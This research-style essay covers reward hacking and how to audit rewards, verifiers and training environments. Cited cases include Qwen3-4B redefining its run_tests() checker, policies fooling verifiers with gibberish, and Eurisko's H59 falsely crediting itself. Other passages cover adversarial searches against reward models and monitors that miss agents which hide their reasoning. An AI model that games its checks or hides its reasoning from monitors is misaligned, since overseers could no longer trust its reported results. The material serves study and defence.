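GRPO already limits the effect of one huge reward because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0 and the fifth scores 1, the fifth has an advantage of 2, and its advantage is still 2 if it scores 1,000. This division can also undo the sigmoid's flattening. If four answers have r − r_ref = 5 and one has 6, the sigmoid shrinks the difference to 0.004, but dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantage of 2.

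The results fit this account. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward. With the sigmoid applied to the reward, the win rate also fell while the proxy reward rose, but it ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the win rate didn't collapse with either reward, and the raw reward gave a slightly higher final win rate (0.84, compared with 0.81 for the sigmoid). DPO, which has no explicit reward to bound, reached a win rate of about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B.

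Most of these win rates come from language models acting as judges. As a check, two of the researchers rated 200 answers from runs with the sigmoid. They agreed with each other on 78% and with the judge, GPT-5-nano, on about 75%, and their overall win rates were within three points of the judge's. This supports the judge's ratings of answers from sigmoid runs, but the sample contained none from runs with raw or clipped rewards. Judging errors could hardly explain a fall from 50% to 0.1%, though they might explain the gap between 67% and 71%. Gao and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, avoid the issue by treating the gold model's scores as the truth, so their curves show how one model's scores depart from another's and may differ from curves based on human ratings.

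The policies were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters in Fu and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, which is mildly reassuring about the effect of size, but Pan and colleagues' sudden drops are a reason not to extrapolate to frontier models. Even on small models, the sigmoid improved the best checkpoint only a little. Its main benefit was keeping the model good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a suitable time.

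### A loss with no floor

Unlearning, which makes a trained model forget particular data, provides a clear example of an unbounded training objective. Ordinary training raises the probability π of each text in the data. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses this by minimising log π for the texts to forget. This loss has no lower bound, because log π approaches negative infinity as π approaches zero.

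*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors. A version of Llama-2-7B that had been trained on all 200 was then trained to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. On the 1% task, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Models trained this way soon lost their other abilities and produced gibberish.

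Their replacement, NPO, minimises

(2/b)·log(1 + (π/π₀)^b),

where π₀ is the text's probability under the starting model and b is a positive setting. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2π^b/(π^b + π₀^b), which shrinks as the model forgets. With b = 1, the factor is 1 at the start and 0.02 once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

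A floor on the loss doesn't limit how far the model's parameters can move. NPO's loss reaches zero only if the probability does, which no finite parameters can achieve in an ordinary language model, so training keeps lowering the probability. Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Suppose log π is the only number being trained and b = 1. Under gradient ascent, it falls by 1,000 by time 1,000 and by 1,000,000 by time 1,000,000. Under NPO, it falls by 7.6 and 14.5 over the same periods. A reward model's score gap grows in the same slow way when every comparison in its data is unanimous.

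Reports differ on how much this protects the model. Zhang and colleagues say that NPO resolves the collapse. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) found that NPO lowered a model's utility score, a measure of its remaining abilities, from 0.76 to 0.11 when the task was to forget 5% of the authors. Both findings are compatible with the theorem, which limits the speed of the drift but does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. NPO's loss also has no term for the data the model should remember. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by adding a second term that trains on that data. With suitable weights on the two terms, the model could forget up to 90% of the authors and keep a utility above 0.55.

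Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words in each text, but utility still fell by 74%. They point out that a model can make a word less likely by raising its scores for all other words, which disturbs unrelated answers. They preserved most of the utility by lowering the unwanted word's own score and training the model to keep the ordinary words around it.

### Quantities that should stay at a target

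Language models can also act as if a quantity should grow forever when the objective tells them to hold it steady. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave simple control tasks to Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, without training them. Each model did ten trials of each task, with 100 steps per trial. At each step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards and chose a number.

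In one task, the model decides how much to eat to keep a body's internal level near a target while random changes push the level up or down. Each unit eaten adds 1 to the reward. When the level is more than 10 from the target, each unit of deviation subtracts 10 per step, so overeating loses far more reward than it gains. Both models mostly kept the level near the target. With two independent levels to control, they often did well at first and then drove one level far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini ate 325 units at step 99, when the level was already more than 10,000 above the target. It gained 325 for eating on that step and lost about 110,000 for the deviation.

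Another task had two stocks with diminishing returns and a limit of ten units to add per step. The best plan keeps the stocks balanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. By the task's formulas, it earned about 254 from its harvests, while an even split would have earned about 337. A separate penalty for imbalance subtracted another 460 on the last step alone. Telling the models that balance earns more reward helped, but some trials still failed.

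The models lost reward by behaving this way, so this isn't reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest the models may fall back on maximising, or may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. In the trial with 325 units, the amount eaten rose by exactly five on most of the later steps, which looks more like copying. Repeating the trials without the history would help separate the two explanations. The study reports only selected failures and no overall failure rates, so it shows that these two models can move further and further from a target, but not how often they do or whether current models would.

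### A bounded reward that a model learned to exploit

In another experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to solve medium and hard coding problems. A solution that passed the tests earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5, so no answer could earn more than 3.5. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but did not mention that the model's own code could redefine this function.

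In every run, the model learned within about 80 to 100 training steps to replace the function that checked its answers. Some of its replacement functions returned without checking anything, and others checked only answers that the model had written into them. After training, 79% of its answers to test problems failed the real tests but passed the model's own version. Another 14% were correct but still redefined the function. Before training, the model had cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers.

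A lower ceiling would not have helped, because a cheating answer and a correct one earn the same 3.5 points. If the model can solve a fifth of the problems, honest answers earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 points on average, while cheating earns 3.5 every time. The real tests identify cheating exactly, so this result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The result comes from one small model and one deliberately planted loophole, so it can't show how often real training environments have such faults.

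The researchers then subtracted 3 points from answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. With a perfect monitor, cheating almost disappeared and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs still learned to cheat. With this monitor, a cheating answer scores 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, more than the 0.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer. The penalty would have to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33 points, to make cheating the worse choice.

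## Searching and auditing a reward function before optimisation

Sometimes nobody can prove where a reward function's highest scores lie, because the function is too large for verification tools or is a program that runs other programs. A designer can still look for bad candidates with high scores before training a policy. If the designer finds none, how reassuring that is depends on how the candidates were chosen and who judged them.

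### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one candidate in 1,000. A designer who checks 100 random candidates has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But if the overrated candidates also get the highest scores, a search that takes the favourite among 1,000 will pick one of them whenever the pool contains one. The probability of that is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that if a surrogate overrates a share p of candidates by more than some tolerance, the candidate it scores highest among N is one of those overrated with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 10,000 candidates, this bound is close to 1 unless p is very small. The actual risk can be much lower, because overrating a poor candidate does no harm if its inflated score is still below that of a good one.

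R², a common measure of accuracy that equals 1 for perfect predictions, can be high despite such errors, just as the average error can be low despite the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' construction. In one of Ma and Zhao's examples, half of 10,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the surrogate's only error is scoring one worthless candidate 1.1. R² is 0.9995, but the surrogate ranks that candidate first. Conversely, a surrogate that predicts 0 and 10 for two candidates worth 0 and 1 has an R² of −161 but picks the better one.

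Selecting the highest-scoring candidate causes overprediction even if the errors average zero. If all candidates are equally good, the one selected is the one with the largest error. For independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, its score is too high by about 2.5σ on average in a pool of 100, 3.9σ in a pool of 10,000 and 4.9σ in a pool of a million. Ma and Zhao prove that the average overprediction in a pool of N candidates is at most 2σ√(log N) if the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that it can grow at this rate. If the probability of an error larger than t instead fell as 1/t², the overprediction would grow roughly like √N. A finite sample is a poor guide to which kind of tail a reward has.

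### The champion audit

Ma and Zhao's remedy is to check only the candidates that the surrogate would select. Their champion audit works like this:

1. Fix the surrogate, the source of candidates, the pool size N that the search will use, and the largest acceptable overprediction.
2. Draw a fresh pool of N candidates and let the surrogate score them all.
3. Run the true evaluation on the highest-scoring candidate only, and record whether its score was too high by more than the tolerance.
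4. Repeat with new pools.

If 300 champions in a row pass, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of champions fail, because a failure rate of 1% would produce such a run only 4.9% of the time. This takes 300 true evaluations, whatever the pool size. An audit of random candidates would have to show that p is below about 0.0001 to give the same guarantee for pools of 100, which takes about 30,000 true evaluations without a failure.

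A random audit can also reject a safe surrogate. One cautious surrogate in Ma and Zhao's experiments overrated 4.8% of random candidates, but its champions from pools of 100 never failed. Ma and Zhao also fitted the same type of linear model twice to the same kind of data, and the two fits overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. With pools of 1,000, one fit's champions never failed and the other's always did.

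Ma and Zhao call the guarantee from a passed audit a licence. One licence that takes less work to obtain sets a floor for the true value of future champions. The designer evaluates 120 champions and uses the twelfth-lowest value as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later champions from the same source will fall below it. Ma and Zhao compared this with a standard method that sets the floor using 120 random candidates. Across 16 test configurations, champions fell below the standard method's floors up to 99% of the time and below the audit's floors at most 15% of the time.

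### Good candidates that the surrogate misses

A champion can pass this audit even if the surrogate has underrated a much better candidate. Suppose the champion has a predicted and true value of 80, and the same pool contains a candidate with a true value of 95 that the surrogate scored at 40. The champion's value was not overpredicted, but the designer loses 15 by choosing it. This loss is called regret, and measuring it directly would require evaluating the whole pool.

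Each round of Ma and Zhao's test for regret uses two true evaluations to compare the champion of one pool with a single new candidate. The test counts how often the new candidate is better by more than a tolerance ε. If this happens with probability q, the chance that a pool of N contains a candidate better than its champion by more than ε is at most N·q, since any of the N could have been the new candidate. To show that this chance is at most 10% for pools of 100, the designer needs evidence that q is at most 0.1%. That takes about 3,000 rounds, or 6,000 evaluations, in which no new candidate beats the champion by more than ε.

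They also prove that any audit of regret needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to N/ρ, where ρ is the acceptable failure rate. In the proof, the surrogate gives low scores to half of all candidates, and the only valuable ones may be in any one of N/(4ρ) small groups within that half. The groups look identical, so the auditor has to evaluate candidates from one group after another. For pools of 100, a failure rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 112 evaluations. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an audit that needs only about a fiftieth as many evaluations as theirs.

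The regret test can also reject a perfect surrogate. If ε is 0, a new candidate beats the best of 99 others with probability 1/100, so the bound N·q is 1 and guarantees nothing. The test is useful only if such improvements rarely exceed ε. For reward hacking, overprediction is usually the more urgent fault, because the optimiser ends up with a bad output that scores highly.

### How well the audits predict results

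Ma and Zhao compared these diagnostics on three design problems for which they knew the true value of every candidate: 1,152 and 576 settings for two kinds of machine-learning model, and 15,625 neural network designs. They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, half on random candidates and half only on candidates from the worse half of the range. They measured each surrogate's average regret when used to choose from pools of 100 candidates.

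Across the six combinations of problem and training data, the rank correlation between q and regret was 0.89 to 0.99. For R² it was 0.59 to 0.80 on the two smaller problems and only 0.33 to 0.38 on the neural network designs. The test for q imitates the selection it is meant to predict, so a strong correlation is unsurprising when q comes from thousands of rounds. The correlation with only 120 rounds, which is more informative, was still 0.80 to 0.94.

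A licence expires when the designer retrains the surrogate or the source of candidates changes. Retraining matters because a new fit can have its errors in different places, as the two linear fits show. If a change in the source shifts the probability of any set of candidates by at most β, the failure rate for pools of N candidates can rise by up to N·β. For pools of 100, a shift of 1% can therefore make the guarantee worthless in the worst case. In Ma and Zhao's tests, old licences first broke their limit at a shift of about 20%, but a designer usually can't measure the shift, so repeating the audit is safer. Ma and Zhao licensed 12 surrogates for one image dataset and renewed the licences for two others, using 120 evaluations each, and all 24 renewed licences held.

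Auditing the starting policy's outputs works well for best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning deliberately changes the policy that generates the candidates. A policy with a KL divergence of 30 nats from the starting policy has moved as far as taking the best of about 3 × 10^13 samples would, which is too many outputs to score. To find out what training might reach, the designer has to search in a way that resembles training.

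### Searching against a second judge

In Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the search is itself a training run. A language model learns to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. It earns

R₁ − λ·R₂

if the target's score R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt, and a heavily reduced reward otherwise. R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is usually above 1. Without the second model, the search would also collect answers that deserve their high scores. This work takes place before anyone trains the policy that developers want to use.

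Bukharin and colleagues first tested the method with a gold reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. An attack counted only if the target model scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The search succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while ordinary training against the same reward, continued well past its best point, succeeded on 1.3%. The method also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. One of these had 340 billion parameters, while the searching model had only 8 billion. Some of the highly scored answers were plainly poor, such as text with no punctuation.

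They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the search stopped succeeding. Policies could train against the repaired model for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The search misses mistakes that the two reward models share, because it gets no extra reward for an answer that both overrate. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with an Auditor, a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations. A Hacker policy learns to earn high rewards without being flagged, while the Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's outputs from answers that people preferred. The reward model stays fixed throughout.

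This contest can run before the main training, but the Auditor is still needed during training. The Auditor multiplies each reward by a number that falls towards zero as the answer looks more like an exploit. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the visible tests of a coding problem.

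| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model repaired as in Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor reduces rewards | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did best, but gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. Multiplying a reward by a fraction such as 0.1 lowers it only if it is positive. If the Auditor multiplied a flagged answer's reward of −2 by 0.1, the reward would rise to −0.2. Human comparisons don't give a reward model a natural zero, so developers would have to choose one carefully.

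### What a failed search proves

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested such models for mathematics in three increasingly demanding ways.

They began by editing existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution should not affect its score, and it changed most scores by less than 0.1. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question should lower its score sharply. Scores from Skywork, a 7-billion-parameter model, typically fell by about 0.8, but those from Qwen, another model of that size, hardly changed.

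Next, Tiwari and colleagues used the models' gradients to search for short token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. For a smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same sequence raised scores on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model reached only 0.35. With Qwen, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. They attribute Qwen's resistance to its scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its worst step.

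Finally, they trained a language model on competition problems with a process reward model as the only reward. The reward rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. The language model exploited Qwen as well, by writing very short solutions that contained hardly any mathematics and so avoided errors. The gradient search could not have found this exploit, since it only added tokens to existing solutions.

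The test with rephrased solutions was also misleading. It suggested that style barely affects the scores, but 43% of the reward gained in training came from style. A reward model's scores can be insensitive to style in ordinary solutions but sensitive to it in the unusual ones that an optimiser produces.

A failed search therefore proves only that one method, with one budget and one set of allowed changes, found nothing. It can't rule out a fault, whereas an exact test on the weights of a small ReLU network can. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a case in which researchers retrained a language-model judge on exploits found by a search. The retraining prevented all eight collapses seen in training runs with the original judge. Even so, a fresh search found inputs that made the retrained judges accept wrong answers in 9% to 31% of cases. A failed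 search is better evidence that there is no fault if it resembles the planned training and has a larger budget. Passing a champion audit gives a numerical guarantee, but only for the pool size and source of candidates that the designer audited.

### A more accurate verifier that training exploited

When a model is trained on mathematics, a verifier checks whether its answer matches the reference answer. Rule-based verifiers reject some correct answers because of their format, so Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, added a language model to reconsider the rejected ones. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this job improved its results on a fixed test set of rejected answers. Precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and recall (the share of correct answers that were accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

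The fine-tuned verifier then supplied part of the reward for a policy with 7 billion parameters. After about 450 training iterations, the reward jumped, while the score from GPT-4o, an independent judge, diverged from it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Fine-tuning had made the verifier a worse reward even though it improved its accuracy. At its best, the policy averaged 55.6% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with rules alone and 57.3% for one trained with the verifier before fine-tuning.

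Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly with 13 types of deceptive answer. One type fooled the verifier 22% of the time before fine-tuning and 35% afterwards. The original verifier was already easy to fool, but the policy never learned to exploit it, perhaps because the policy was too weak. Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. The deceptive answers shown in the main results fooled one such verifier at most about 1% of the time, and when they trained a policy against it, the verifier's scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

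This test was a better guide than accuracy, although it covers only known exploits. *HARVE* (2026) applies a similar test to eight open reward models. The models scored a good answer higher than one designed to exploit them in 68% to 84% of pairs. An optimiser needs only one exploit that works, and one model's rate fell to 21% on a single type.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how common the error is. In one study they review, researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the trained model's accuracy fell only from 76% to 72%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word, and accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6%. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

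### Reward code and training environments

Language models can write the program that computes a reward. Before training, the designer can search this program for missing limits and for action loops that accumulate reward, but those checks don't show which of several sound rewards will train the learner to do the task. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards by pausing a training run, copying the learner and briefly training each copy with a different reward. It then scores all the copies with the same trusted measure of success.

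The comparison was unreliable while the learner was still poor at the task, because it hadn't reached the states where the rewards differ. On a simulated robot task, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent hints, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the real goal. Starting with the first reward and switching to the second gave an average final success of 0.16 over eight runs, compared with 0.02 for using the second throughout. No single schedule was best for all sets of rewards that language models had written.

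The method works during training, so it can't be used to approve a reward in advance. With four pauses, three rewards and 1,000 steps per copy, it adds 12,000 training steps, plus any repeats. A short trial can also miss an exploit that takes hundreds of iterations to appear, like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

For coding tasks, the fault is often in the training environment, which includes the files, tools and tests around a problem. A designer can audit the environment before training by telling a capable model to cheat and checking whether it still passes the tests. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) collects 331 environments from popular open benchmarks where such cheating works, along with 3,632 recorded exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each record proves that its environment has a fault, much as an improving ray proves that a linear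 program is unbounded. Repairing the environments takes most of the work, because each exploit is specific to its task and no change to the shared testing software would remove them all.

An environment that withstands one attempt to exploit it may fail under repeated attempts. According to Gupta and Joshi, an attacker with a single attempt got a known-wrong program past the tests in 18% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%. One automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But when language models wrote new tests, 62% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct solution.

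*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known loopholes, such as a hidden solution or readable tests, in 89 tasks so that researchers can measure exactly how often a model cheats by using them. The benchmark doesn't detect loopholes that nobody planted.

### Warnings during training

Once training has begun, developers can also examine what the policy produces. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test that changes an answer's format but keeps its content, then changes its content but keeps its format. The test computes roughly F/(F + C), where F and C are the average drops in score from the format and content changes, and raises an alarm when the ratio is high. In the paper's examples, a good summary has an F of 0.08 and a C of 0.15, which gives a ratio of 0.35. A repetitive summary padded with bullet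 points has an F of 0.31 and a C of −0.12, because changing the content raised its score. Its ratio is 1.6, although the paper gives 1 as the maximum, so the formula needs care when one of the drops is negative.

On 1,200 answers that people had labelled, about 74% of the method's alarms were correct, and it caught 79% of the cases where the policy was exploiting its judge. Akter and colleagues saved each model at ten points in training and combined the test with two other detectors. The combination typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. The method can therefore limit the damage from a bad reward, but it can't be used to vet a reward before training. It also detects only the kinds of change that its designers thought to test.

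Developers can also have a judge read records of what an agent did. In Terminal Wrench, a language-model judge caught 82% of exploits with a false alarm rate of 5%. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and the instruction to cheat, its detection rate fell to 44%. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to do the same job at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. On a test set without the instruction to cheat, the network caught 83% of exploits, compared with 71% for the judge. But the network relied even more heavily on the agent's reasoning. A version trained without the reasoning caught only 23%, so an agent that stopped explaining its actions would often escape detection.

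### The cost of a trustworthy second judge

Every method here needs a judge other than the reward under test. If a person needs five minutes to evaluate an answer, the 300 evaluations in a champion audit take 25 hours, and the 6,000 in a regret audit take 500 hours. The judge also has to be more accurate than the guarantee it supports. If it wrongly fails 1% of good champions, a perfect reward function will appear to have about three failures in 300. If it misses half of the bad ones, a certified failure rate of 1% could really be 2%.

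Using several language models as judges adds less information than their number suggests, because they make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges. A judge that shares the reward model's blind spot could miss every failure in that area. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, but those answers had not been optimised against a judge.

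The surrogate's predictions can't be used to check the surrogate either. In Ma and Zhao's two-candidate example, the surrogate swaps the candidates' values. If the designer records its predictions as measurements, each repetition makes the result look more certain, and the procedure certifies the wrong candidate without any true evaluations.

When a surrogate fails an audit, true evaluations are most useful for the candidates it ranks highest. Ma and Zhao added known errors to perfect predictions and corrected them one at a time. Starting with the highest predictions, they needed 50 to 530 corrections before the surrogate passed again. When they chose candidates at random, 6,400 corrections were not enough in any case they tested.

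## Case reports from games, simulators and design software

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent's reward was the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

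The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It circled there, timing its laps to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Clark and Amodei don't describe how anyone noticed this behaviour. The score alone would have looked like success, so somebody probably watched the agent play.

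The scoring rules did not limit how often a target could give points. A bonus for finishing would not have solved this. Suppose a lap of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and earns 30 points, while finishing the race earns 1,000 in total. After 34 laps, which take less than six minutes, circling has earned more than finishing would, and a bigger bonus only delays this.

If a game could go on forever, the undiscounted score would be unbounded. OpenAI doesn't mention a time limit, but an average score has to come from games that ended or that somebody stopped, so the agent's totals were finite. A full search for loops that keep scoring points would have needed a list of the game's states, which is hard to get for a commercial game. A designer could still have checked whether any target gives points more than once, and compared the points per minute from waiting beside it with those from racing.

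Later retellings changed some details. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward given to the agent, whereas in OpenAI's account they were the game's score. The AI Incident Database classifies the case as happening after deployment, although OpenAI described an experiment with an internal benchmark.

### An overflow in a braking simulator

Robert Feldt used genetic programming to evolve programs that control a system for stopping landing aircraft with a cable (Feldt, 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*). This method scores a population of programs, then recombines and randomly changes the better ones to make the next generation. A simulator ran each program on 25 landings and penalised it for stopping the aircraft too late and for exceeding limits on the force in the cable, the force on the aircraft's hook and the deceleration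 of the pilot. A perfect program would score zero, so the objective was bounded.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes what went wrong in 1997. Evolution produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt had expected the problem to be hard, and nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator. The controllers were creating a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, which earned a perfect score.

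Feldt's 1998 paper and the description of the experiment in Feldt (1999), *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, confirm the task but don't mention the overflow. Both papers put the system on a runway, while the 2018 collection puts it on an aircraft carrier. The best of the 80 controllers in the 1998 paper failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings and the worst on 3,609, so these were probably not the programs in the anecdote. Feldt does warn in the 1998 paper that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, calling it "a single point of failure".

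The collection calls the fault a floating-point overflow, but in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that grows too large becomes infinity. Integers can roll over instead, so the simulator may have converted the force to an integer.

A simple physics check would have exposed the fault before any evolution. The most energetic aircraft in Feldt's requirements carries 8.81 × 10⁷ joules and has to stop within 335 metres. Dividing the energy by the distance gives an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons, so the simulator is wrong if it shows this aircraft stopping in that distance with a lower peak force. Another test is to raise the brake pressure in steps and check that the force never drops. The brake pressure needed a limit to keep it in the range where the simulator's arithmetic worked. The objective itself, unlike the boat's score, didn't need one.

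The same check would also be useful for results that look merely convenient. In the 1999 paper, none of 400 evolved controllers exceeded the limit on cable force, and Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. Before buying one, an engineer would want to know that the simulator calculates high forces correctly.

### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Eurisko was a program from around 1980 that searched for new concepts and new heuristics (rules of thumb to guide its own search). Each concept and heuristic had a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which Eurisko raised or lowered according to how useful the item had been. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO*, the original account, that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999.

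Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined H59 they couldn't see what it was doing so well. They monitored it and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko calculated Worth from that record, so H59 raised its own Worth by falsifying the record rather than by changing the number directly.

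This score was bounded, but lowering the maximum from 1,000 to 10 would not have fixed the fault, because the designers had included no check on which heuristics could be given credit. To find such a fault beforehand, a designer can list everything the optimiser can change and see whether the list includes the score, the code that computes it or the records that code uses. Eurisko could change all three. Lenat found the problem hard to fix because the heuristics could also change any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

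Eurisko also found loopholes in other people's rules. Lenat used it to design fleets for a 1981 space-battle game tournament in which each player had a fixed budget. The game's designers had concluded from a detailed linear programming model that about 20 huge ships were best. Eurisko settled on 96 smaller ones and won. One rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

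The fleet also included a tiny ship that enemies could rarely hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would effectively start again. Lenat pointed out to his last opponent that he could repeat this forever, and the opponent surrendered. The organisers banned repairs the following year. A search of the rules for cycles that restore a fleet without loss could have found this loop, which the linear model evidently did not reveal.

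Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win, because he had checked the results after every 12 hours or so of computing and removed heuristics he thought were bad. His paper is also the main evidence for the story of H59. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame notes that few people ever saw the program work and describes finding its code in a public archive in 2023. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version that runs in *EURISKO*, so someone could now try to reproduce H59.

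### Limits that experts take for granted

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains several shorter cases in which the missing item is easy to identify afterwards:

| Task | What the optimiser produced | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Design a system of lenses | A lens more than 20 metres thick | A limit on thickness |
| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | All the atoms at the same point | A rule against overlap |
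| Win at five-in-a-row on an infinite board | Moves so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory | A limit on distance |
| Repair a sorting program | A program that returned an empty list | A test that no numbers had disappeared |
| Repair a program within a limit on processor time | Programs that slept forever | A limit on elapsed time |

The last three scores were bounded, because a program can't win more games than it plays or pass more tests than there are. The lens system outperformed two families of designs from an earlier study by a factor of two, but the anecdote doesn't give the formula for its score, so we can't tell whether even thicker lenses would have scored higher.

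The carbon case may have been unbounded. If the model's energy falls without limit as two atoms approach, no arrangement has the lowest energy. If the energy levels off, a minimum exists but is physically impossible. The physicists could have found out which was true by calculating the energy of two atoms at smaller and smaller distances. Instead they discovered the fault when the optimiser exploited it, and they added a rule against overlap. The result of the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

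### Checks for automated code optimisation

Engineers now meet the same faults when language models optimise code. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses language models to rewrite part of a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Its user guide, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, describes three risks. If the objective adds up several scores, AlphaEvolve may raise only one of them. If constraints are only penalties, it may score higher by breaking them. It may also find inputs that make the evaluator return a falsely high score, for example through floating-point edge cases or leaked test data.

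If solutions keep breaking a constraint despite a penalty, Google Cloud's guide recommends raising the penalty's weight substantially. The penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the constraint, but nobody knows the largest possible gain when AlphaEvolve can rewrite the program freely, so a weight that worked in one run may be too low in the next. If the problem persists, Google Cloud suggests telling the language model that solutions which break the constraint are invalid whatever they score. This may change what the model proposes, but it doesn't change the objective. It would be safer for the evaluator to reject those solutions outright, as Google Cloud recommends for programs that contain forbidden commands.

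The guide's other checks would have caught some of the older cases:

- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see, and confirm that nothing outside the editable part has changed. This resembles Lenat's protected code.
- Search the program for commands that could reach the operating system or run hidden code. In one of the 2018 anecdotes, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the evaluator gave every program a perfect score.
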